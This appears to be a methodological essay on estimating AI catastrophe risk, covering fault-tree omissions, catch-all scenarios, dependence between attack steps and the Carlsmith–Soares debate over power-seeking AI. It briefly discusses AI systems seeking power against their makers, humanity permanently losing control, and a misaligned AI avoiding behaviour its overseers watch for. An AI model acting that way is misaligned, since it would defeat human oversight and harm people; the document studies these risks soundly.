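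### How well people notice what is missing

A team might hope that expert reviewers would point out missing scenarios. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their original paper) describes a 1978 test of how well people notice such gaps. The three psychologists drew a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants divided a set of imaginary failures among the branches.

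College students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned those branches 39% of failures, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and put 23% under "all other problems" when the right figure was about 61%.

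Expertise helped, but experienced garage mechanics who saw a shortened tree still gave "all other problems" about half the share it should have had.

In a later experiment, reported in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994), people again moved only part of the missing causes' probability to the "all other" branch. Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations. The missing causes might not come to mind (availability), people might file them under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), or people might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can add to it.

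If people were only filing a dead battery under "starting system", the total would still be right, and clearer labels would fix the problem. But clearer labels won't help a risk model if people never think of the cause. Missing causes are probably harder to think of for AI than for cars, since the mechanics had at least seen most of the missing faults before.

The participants in the experiment divided up failures that they knew had happened, so any share they failed to put under "all other problems" went to the other branches. In a risk model, however, each scenario gets its own frequency, so the total leaves out the probability of any forgotten scenario. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook omissions, but it does not measure how much omissions lower a risk estimate.

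To test expert review, Murray and colleagues took 12 probabilities from one of their models, falsified three of them along with the reasons given, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three false ones. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that experts can spot a wrong number when they see it. Modelers could test whether reviewers notice missing scenarios in a similar way, by deleting an important scenario from the list and seeing whether the reviewers ask for it. This would take little effort, and the fault-tree results suggest that many reviewers would fail the test.

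### Giving the missing scenarios a probability

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all scenario, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed. It covers scenarios missing from the list, just as a leak term covers routes missing from a single scenario, but its numbers are difficult to choose.

Asking experts to estimate the catch-all by intuition puts them in the same position as the students in the fault-tree experiment. Suppose the listed scenarios have an expected loss of 100 and the missing ones account for 47% of the true total, which is then 188. Experts who behaved like the students would assign the catch-all 14% and report a total of 116, which includes less than a fifth of the missing loss.

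A better starting point is the record of earlier lists. The 1975 reactor study had not properly modelled the routes behind two of the three commercial core melts, so it would have needed a catch-all category about twice as frequent as all its listed accidents combined. The launch-vehicle comparison's ratios of missed to known risk would mean multiplying the listed total by between two, for an unhurried project, and ten, for a very rushed one. Rocket ratios are unlikely to carry over exactly to AI, but they are a better guide than assuming the list missed nothing. Risk modellers could also build their own record by taking a list of AI threats from a few years ago and counting how many of the serious incidents since then were on it.

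The catch-all needs a loss as well as a frequency, and using the average loss of the listed events can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the analyst in the four-class example forgets the rarest class but adds a catch-all with exactly the right frequency, 1 in 10,000. Not knowing how bad the missing events are, the analyst gives them the average loss of the listed events, about 12. The catch-all then adds about 0.001 to the expected loss, but the missing class contributes 10. Scenarios that are missing because they have never happened are likely to be rarer than the listed ones, and some will be far worse. The catch-all should therefore have a wide range of possible losses, including extreme ones.

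Critics can fairly say that a large catch-all for unlisted scenarios is little more than a guess and gives a developer nothing to fix. Both are good reasons to move scenarios out of the catch-all and onto the list.

### Building the list from what the system can do

Assessors can find more scenarios by starting from the AI system instead of from past incidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts risk assessment methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or sending messages) and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each item could hold back or enable a harm, how the items interact, and what could go wrong through incompetence as well as competence. They then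 trace paths forward from the system's properties to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the properties that would enable them.

This approach can identify scenarios with no precedent. If a system can write malware and has access to a hospital's network, the assessor lists that pair even if no one has combined the two before. Tracing backward from harms also helps, because an assessor can start from "a city's water supply fails" without needing an example of an AI system causing it.

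The drawback is that the approach produces many combinations. A list of only 40 properties has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic "but potentially overwhelming". Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, though Wisakanto co-authored their paper.

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the work manageable by having assessors place each scenario in bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude. This loses accuracy, but without it a tail scenario would often get no estimate and so count as zero in the total. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction is usually much closer to the truth than zero.

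The list still depends on people's imagination. Someone has to choose the properties and recognise which combinations are dangerous, and an AI system may have capabilities its developers have not discovered.

### Dark speculation

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, they must estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. The instructions specify the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind.

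In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar routine for advanced AI. They want to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They sort catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to keep moving catastrophes from the third group into the second.

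In each round, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. A separate group of experienced underwriters (the people who price risks for insurers) then estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The organisers add the result to the estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publish the new total and commission another story.

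The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate their losses if the bomb goes off but not the probability that it will. Probability is harder to estimate, especially for a detailed scenario. The chance of that bomb exploding on that corner on that morning is practically zero. A risk model needs the chance of any event of the kind the scenario illustrates, such as a radioactive bomb exploding in a large city. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that it is an open question which details an underwriter needs.

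They also compare their procedure mathematically with an analyst who relies on observed history. In the model, catastrophes of type k happen at random with an average frequency of λₖ per year and an average loss of ξₖ, so their expected loss is λₖξₖ. The history-only analyst has a probability πₖ of taking account of a type that has been imagined but never observed. Relative to an analyst who includes every imagined type, the expected error is

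Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖ ξₖ

summed over the imagined types. Since πₖ cannot be greater than 1, none of the terms can be positive, and the history-only estimate is on average too low.

For example, suppose people have imagined one type of catastrophe that happens once in 100 years and causes a loss of 1,000, and another that happens once in 1,000 years and causes a loss of 50,000. Their expected losses are 10 and 50 a year. If the history-only analyst has a 20% chance of considering each, the estimate is too low by an average of 48 a year, which is 80% of 60. The analyst also underestimates the variance of losses, and nearly all of that error comes from the rarer type, because variance depends on the square of the loss.

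Carpenter and colleagues extend the model to an analyst who gradually becomes more aware of imagined risks without any formal programme. In this case, organised speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps more if the analyst starts out less aware or improves more slowly.

The main result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model measures the history-only analyst's error against the speculating analyst's estimate rather than the truth, and it assumes that errors in the imagined losses average to zero. If those assumptions hold, adding scenarios can only bring the total closer to the truth. The mathematics shows which quantities matter, but it is not evidence that real underwriters can estimate imagined catastrophes without bias.

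Neither analyst accounts for catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues note that the speculating analyst might even underestimate the risk of these, because having speculated makes the analyst more confident. Even a long list of scenarios therefore needs a catch-all category for unimagined ones.

Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because malicious people could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might avoid the behaviour its overseers were watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, but this would make it harder for different groups to pool their work.

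### Whether vivid stories inflate the estimate

One objection to dark speculation is that a frightening story makes its events seem more likely than they are, which would replace an underestimate with an overestimate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a story could be so alarming that the inflated estimate leads a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. This is most likely in the first few rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the bad one.

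Carpenter and colleagues' main protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that nobody has to judge the plausibility of their own story. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. Suppose a writer raises the loss in a story from $1 million to $1 billion. Unless the underwriters cut their frequency estimate at least a thousandfold, the expected loss goes up. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters can make such adjustments, but they have not tested this. A vivid story can also still sway the underwriters, since they have to read it.

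In the fault-tree study, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a tree had only small effects on people's judgements, but that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. If the same is true of catastrophe stories, a single vivid story may distort estimates less than ten variations on one attack, each with its own small probability. Underwriters could guard against this by estimating the frequency of the whole class before reading any stories, then dividing that figure among the stories.

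Organisers could also measure the inflation directly by mixing in stories, written in the same style, about events with a known frequency, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. If underwriters overestimated those events threefold, that would be a reason to reduce their other estimates, though the bias might differ for events without a record.

The objection justifies checks of this kind, but not a return to a list drawn only from history. Critics can see and challenge an inflated estimate, but the fault-tree experiments showed that people are much worse at noticing that an estimate is missing.

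### Dividing the effort among classes

These remedies all lengthen the list, so the team has to decide how much work to put into each part. Sampling theory gives an exact answer for a simple version of this problem. Suppose an analyst can study 100 cases and wants to estimate the average loss per case. Of all cases, 99% belong to a common class whose losses have a standard deviation of 1, and 1% belong to a rare class whose losses have a standard deviation of 1,000. The analyst chooses how many cases to draw from each class, then weights each class's average loss by its true share of all cases.

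The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the estimate is most precise if the number of cases from each class is proportional to the class's share of all cases times its standard deviation:

nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ

Here n is the total number of cases studied, Wₕ is the share of class h and σₕ is its standard deviation. The product Wₕσₕ is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the rare class and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the common class. The rare class should therefore get 10 / 10.99, or 91%, of the effort, although it makes up only 1% of cases.

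The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, shows how much the choice matters. It equals the square root of Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ.

| Way of dividing 100 cases | Rare class | Common class | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to frequency | 1 | 99 | 10.0 |
| Neyman's rule, with the rare spread wrongly guessed as 10 | 9 | 91 | 3.3 |
| Evenly | 50 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Neyman's rule | 91 | 9 | 1.1 |

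If the average loss in each class equals its standard deviation, the true overall average is about 11. Dividing the effort in proportion to frequency then gives a standard error almost as large as that average, while Neyman's rule reduces the error to a tenth of the average.

Dividing the budget by frequency does not bias the estimate as long as the rare class gets at least one case. With a budget of 50 cases, however, the rare class's share is half a case. An analyst who rounds this down to zero and leaves the class out will report an average of about 1, which is 91% too low. A rule that looks fair can therefore produce a systematic underestimate when the budget is small.

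Neyman's rule requires knowing the spread of losses in each class in advance, and nobody knows it for rare catastrophes. Analysts who estimate it from ordinary losses may allocate too little of the budget to the tail, as in the second row of the table. An even split is a sensible precaution. It is close to the split Neyman's rule would give if the rare class's spread were underestimated tenfold, and its standard error is only about 30% above the minimum.

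Rare cases may also cost more to study, because few people have the expertise. The rule then divides each class's product by the square root of the cost per case. If a rare case costs 25 times as much as a common one, the rare class should get 67% of the cases and 98% of the money. When tail scenarios are expensive, it is best to study somewhat fewer of them but still spend most of the budget on them.

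Neyman's rule is only an analogy for AI catastrophes, because there are no real cases to sample and an extra month of analysis may not reduce the uncertainty about a scenario. Murray and colleagues recommend putting effort where it could most change the estimate of risk. To find those places, they suggest checking which quantity's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate, and which disagreements between experts most affect the result. They expect that this will at first favour work on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, over probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

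For example, suppose a team estimates the expected annual loss from phishing at $90 million to $110 million, and from an attack on the power grid at $1 million to $200 million. Phishing may well be the larger risk, but another month of work on it can move the estimated total loss by only about $10 million from the middle of the range. A month of work on the grid could move it by up to $100 million, if there is more to learn.

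A team can get the rough ranges it needs from a quick first pass over the whole list. Spending ten minutes on each, one expert could assign a likelihood band and a severity band to all 560 combinations of actor, target and vector in about 93 hours. That is about a month of half-time work, roughly the time a single detailed model can take. Many of the bands would be wrong, but the team would have a rough figure for every combination before choosing which to model in detail.

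By this standard, the cyber study's nine models are probably weighted too heavily towards common attacks. Six of them cover financially attractive targets, where incidents are frequent and data are relatively plentiful. This was a reasonable practical choice, since experts can estimate such attacks more credibly. But a detailed model adds less where losses can already be estimated from many past incidents. The team would probably have learned more about the tail by replacing one or two of the six with models of attacks on transport or sabotage by the most capable state hackers.

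## Breaking a scenario into steps and linking the steps

After choosing a scenario, a team splits it into steps, estimates a probability for each and combines these into a probability for the whole scenario. The quickest way to combine them is to treat the steps as independent, which can make an attack look thousands of times less likely than it is.

### AND and OR combinations

When every step has to succeed, the steps form an AND combination. An attacker might have to get into a network and then run malicious code there. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of another, the chance that all of them succeed is

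P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When any one of several routes is enough, the routes form an OR combination. The attacker might get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. For independent routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most scenarios combine steps that must all succeed with alternatives where any one is enough. If an attacker has two independent ways into a system and each has a 30% chance of working, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If running the attacker's code then works half the time, the whole attack has a 25.5% chance of succeeding.

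Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE combination, for routes that exclude each other. A thief can send stolen data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but doing both would risk exposure. If each route works half the time, the theft succeeds half the time. Using the OR formula by mistake would give 75%.

Assuming independence saves a lot of work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs and a model with ten has 45. Experts already spend so long estimating the parameters that they have little time left to estimate 45 correlations. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably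 also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

### What a common cause does to the estimate

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases the attackers have an AI system capable of running the whole operation, and that each step then has a 90% chance. In all other cases each step has a chance of about 1.1%. Each step still succeeds 10% of the time on average, so experts who considered the steps one at a time would give the same five figures as before. But the chance that all five succeed is now

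0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.011⁵ ≈ 0.059

This is 5.9%, about 5,900 times the independent estimate. All five inputs are correct, and the error comes entirely from multiplying them as if they were unrelated.

With an OR combination, assuming independence overestimates the risk instead. If the same five probabilities belong to alternative routes, the formula for independent events gives a 41% chance that at least one works. With the common cause, the chance is 15%, because the successes are concentrated in the few cases where the attackers have the capable system.

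These errors are unlikely to cancel out. For n equally likely routes, the OR formula can overstate the chance of success by at most a factor of n, since the true chance cannot be lower than that of a single route. The AND formula can be wrong by far more, because in the five-step example the true probability could be as high as 10%, or 10,000 times the independent estimate. A model built mainly from long chains of required steps will therefore tend to underestimate the risk if its steps share causes.

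Assuming independence can also make an AND estimate too high, when something that helps one step hinders another. Suppose half of all attackers work fast, which gives them a 90% chance of finishing before a deadline but only a 10% chance of staying hidden. The other half work slowly and have the reverse odds. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the two averages gives an estimate of 25%, but either kind of attacker has only a 9% chance of completing both steps. For AI misuse, causes that help every step, such as a more capable system, seem more common than these trade-offs, but a modeller should look for both.

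Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers use what they learn from their first 100 failures to design the next attempt. Treating the attempts as identical and independent then understates the chance of an eventual breach. But assuming independence can also overstate that chance, because attempts against the same target face the same defences. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success on average, independence implies a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If a tenth of targets are weak enough for 10% of attempts to succeed and the rest can't be breached, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success against a randomly chosen target is only 10%.

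Common causes also make the largest losses more likely. Suppose five power companies each have a 10% chance per year of a successful attack, which would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year whether or not the attacks are related. But a model that assumes the attacks are independent puts the chance of losing the full $5 billion at 0.001%, when with the common cause from the earlier example it is 5.9%.

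When a model multiplies quantities that share a common cause, the expected loss can also be higher than the product of their averages. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Suppose AI is equally likely to triple the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage, or to leave all four unchanged. The loss would then either rise 81-fold or stay the same, so the expected loss would rise 41-fold. Multiplying the averages would give only a 16-fold increase, because each quantity doubles on average.

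### Routes missing from the diagram

Even with the right links between steps, the attacker might skip a step that the model treats as essential, for example by buying a password instead of breaking in. The leak term covers such routes. If p is the modelled probability and ℓ is the leak, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p)

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero, which hardly matters when the modelled probability is high. A leak of 1 in 1,000 raises a probability of 5.9% only to 6.0%, but it raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 1,000.

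An analyst who leaves out the leak and reports 1 in 100,000 implies that all the routes missing from the diagram have a combined probability well below 1 in 100,000. Few people could defend that claim for an attack nobody has yet seen.

For common attacks, incident reports can help to set the leak. If investigators found that one in 20 successful attacks had bypassed a supposedly essential step, unlisted routes would account for 5% of successes. For attacks without a record, someone has to estimate the probability of success by an unlisted route. The fault-tree experiments suggest that experts will set this probability too low, but even a low estimate will often be larger than the product of the probabilities in a long chain of steps.

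### The multiple-stage fallacy

In theory, there is an exact way to multiply probabilities when steps are related. Each probability after the first has to be conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the five-step example, the correct conditional probabilities are 10%, 81%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and their product is 5.9%. The second probability is so high because one success is strong evidence that the attackers have the capable AI system. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional estimates, but people may not revise their estimates far enough. An expert who raised the last four probabilities from 10% to 50% would consider that a large revision, but would arrive at 0.6%, about a ninth of the right answer.

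Some writers on AI risk call this and related errors the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

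One unlikely event happening does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast, and the entry accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The comparison in March is better evidence of a flaw in the forecast. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose probably has some strength the forecaster missed, which would also help him in the remaining contests.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Silver. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they need conditional probabilities find it hard to update far enough on the hypothetical success of an earlier stage. He adds that people's estimates drift towards the middle of the scale, so a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more stages. In the *multiple stage fallacy* entry, he calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and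 advises against using it at all.

### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's criticism

The best-known dispute about this method in AI concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave alternative figures in comments on the report.

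| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
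| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith warned of the method's main problems. People may fail to assume the earlier premises are true when estimating later ones, extra premises may lower the final estimate, and the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Because of the last problem, Carlsmith called the 5% a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for other routes. Entering low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%.

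Soares argued that these corrections were too small. If someone splits a claim into n stages and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each, the answer will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

Two comparisons give a little evidence on whether using more premises lowers the estimate. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, which gave about 5% again rather than 12.5%. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. Soares gave 77% for the three-premise version, predicted that six premises would produce a lower figure, and then got 69%. Adding premises did lower Soares's estimate, but by far less than the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, which comes mostly from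 their different views about AI.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival, to check whether the wording mattered. Soares replied that this was the same structure in reverse, since humanity survives if any one of the premises fails, and that a real test would list things that all have to go right. In Soares's example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates, but they show that a cautious-looking forecaster can arrive at a low or a high risk of catastrophe depending on which outcome has the longer list of requirements.

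Carlsmith responded that humanity might not need all three to survive. For instance, it might manage with less than 20 years, or an only moderately competent research community might solve an easy problem. Multiplying probabilities is also reasonable when a claim does require many things to happen, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Carlsmith would add a separate premise for any hidden factor that connects the stages. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

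Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because many of the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds where humanity loses power. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would increase the total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

### Whether to give up multiplying

Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes too far. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and a forecaster who gives only an overall probability can be just as biased. Carlsmith notes that stating a conclusion directly can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

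Listing the premises also shows where people disagree, which the totals alone would not. Soares's total of 69% is about 13 times Carlsmith's 5%, and the third and fifth premises account for a factor of five. Soares and Carlsmith can therefore concentrate on how hard it is to build AI systems that do not seek power, and on whether a large accident would lead to a total loss of control.

Listing too few routes is a more serious fault than listing many steps. Extra steps do no harm if their conditional probabilities are correct, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps leaves out any route that bypasses one of them. Murray and colleagues describe how this happens when modellers divide a step too finely. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, which covers methods the expert would not think to list. If the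 modeller replaces that question with a diagram of specific methods, the estimate omits the unlisted ones. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same small step, so that their combined answers do not describe any attack that could happen.

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding routes carelessly creates the opposite problem. If people are reluctant to give any route less than a 10% chance, ten routes that should each get 1% will produce an estimate of 65% instead of just under 10%. Modellers therefore have to justify each route they add as well as each one they leave out.

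### Linking the steps on a small budget

A team can check whether dependence between steps matters before modeling it. It calculates the scenario's probability twice, first assuming the steps are independent and then assuming the strongest possible dependence, under which the probability that all the steps succeed equals that of the least likely step. For the five-step example, the results are 0.001% and 10%. If both would lead to the same decision, the team doesn't need to model the dependence, provided that no step makes another less likely.

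If they would not, the simplest remedy is to use fewer, coarser steps. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, and they avoid splitting it at all when data show how often the whole step succeeds. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but are not necessary, because including them would wrongly lower the product of the probabilities. They also leave out steps that could fail only for a reason already counted earlier. A team could similarly handle dependence by merging steps that rely on the same skill. However, a coarser model makes it harder to tell where a defence would help most.

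Another remedy is to represent the common cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an event or condition and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents. To link the five attack steps, the modeller adds one parent, "the attackers have a highly capable AI system", and asks for each step's probability with and without it. For ten steps, this takes 21 probabilities instead of 10. Murray and colleagues recommend common parents for causes such as an attacker's skill. Weak testing of the AI system could be another common parent, because it would make many estimates too low at once.

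Bayesian networks become laborious to build if modellers keep adding causes. A step with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders reacting to attackers who then change tactics. They also warn that the numbers describing the links may be too uncertain to be worth adding. Using one parent with rough numbers avoids most of this work, but it misses any common cause that the modeller did not think of.

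Murray and colleagues also take all the quantities in each run of their Monte Carlo simulation from a single expert, which requires no extra estimates. If one expert thinks AI will help attackers at every step, that expert's high figures stay together instead of being mixed with a sceptic's low ones. This preserves differences in outlook between experts, but it doesn't capture the causes that each expert believes affect several steps at once.

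Nuclear engineers use a shortcut called the beta factor for backup equipment that can fail together. They assume that a fixed share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the similar parts at once. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. Both fail on 1 in a million demands if the failures are independent, but on about 1 in 10,000 if β is 10%. Applied to the five attack steps, the same β gives a chance of about 1% that all five succeed. Nuclear analysts can estimate β from records of parts failing together, while an AI modeller would have to guess it. A rough guess is still better than ignoring shared causes, which amounts to setting β to zero.

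The most mathematical option is a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. If Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the chance that quantity i is at most xᵢ, a copula C gives the chance that all the quantities are at or below their limits together:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

A copula lets the modeller estimate each quantity separately and then choose how strongly they move together. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, demonstrates this with an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Using AI at all three stages lowered the average cost from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. The example does not show how much the links between stages contribute to the worst outcomes,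 because Perrier built a small chance of extreme failure into the AI stages and did not run a version with independent stages.

Copulas suit quantities such as costs and delays, because companies may have enough data to measure how these move together. No such data exist for the steps of an unprecedented attack. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues decided against copulas, which seems reasonable. The table compares the methods on the five-step example.

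| Method | Extra numbers needed for ten steps | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | 0.001% |
| Beta factor of 10% | 1 | 1% |
| Common parent, as in the example | 11 | 5.9% |
| Gaussian copula (based on the normal distribution), all correlations 0.5 | 1 if all pairs are alike, otherwise 45 | 0.6% |

The last three results differ because they assume different kinds and strengths of dependence, so the table does not show which method is most accurate. But even the lowest is about 600 times the estimate that assumes independence. It makes sense for a team short of time to merge closely related steps and add one common parent for the AI system's capability. Most of the benefit comes from dropping the independence assumption, and measuring all 45 correlations would add much less.

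## Getting rare-event probabilities from experts

When an attack has never happened, experts have to estimate the probability of each step. Their estimates can be too high or too low, depending partly on whether they know such events from experience or only from descriptions.

### Learning from experience and from descriptions

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students choose between gambles for small sums of real money. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before choosing. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

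The two groups differed in the same direction in all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, which is the usual finding in psychology. Students who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, or roughly seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Even with larger samples, more people see the outcome too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, they should see it twice on average, but Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 will see it less often than that and 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome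 less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Professional experience has the same limits. If 1 in 1,000 break-ins spreads to a power station's control system, a security consultant who has investigated 200 break-ins has an 82% chance of never having seen it happen. Memory can make this worse if people give more weight to recent events, since a rare event is seldom among them. The second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

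Researchers disagree about whether sampling error alone explains the gap between the two groups. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a suggestion by Fox and Hadar that it does. If they are right, showing experts a large shared set of records should fix most of the problem. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size, because it measured choices rather than stated probabilities and its rare events had chances of 2.5% to 20%, far above those of most catastrophes.

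### Why extreme events come to mind too easily

People remember extreme events better than ordinary ones, which can raise their estimates of how likely such events are. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) argues that focusing on extreme events is sensible when there is time to think of only a few outcomes. In one of its examples, an action has a 1 in a million chance of a disaster with a loss of 1 billion units, and its other outcomes hardly matter. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster, but if they imagined outcomes in proportion to probability times size, they would almost always think of it first. Statisticians use the same method, called importance sampling, and then reweight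 the results to remove the bias.

This shortcut leads to good decisions but can produce very bad estimates. The expected loss in the example is about 1,000 units. Under Lieder and colleagues' formula, a person who imagines only the disaster would estimate the loss at 1 billion, which is a million times too high. The person would rightly avoid the action, but the estimate would be useless in a risk model. Reweighting corrects the estimate only once the person has imagined enough outcomes to include some ordinary ones.

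Lieder and colleagues also asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed attention checks, the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Their estimates for murder were about 160 times too high, while those for moving home were about half the true figure. However, they did not significantly overestimate serious injury and illness, which they rated almost as extreme as murder. Murder is much rarer than illness, so part of the error may come from people's trouble with very small numbers rather than from fear.

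Fear can also make people ignore probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a study in which 67 Harvard law students stated how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the cancer plainly, students would pay an average of $241 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to eliminate a risk of 1 in a million. When it described the cancer in gruesome detail, the averages were $250 and $212. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, and willingness to pay is not a probability estimate. But experts who react the same way to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million will probably struggle to tell the two apart when they have to estimate a probability.

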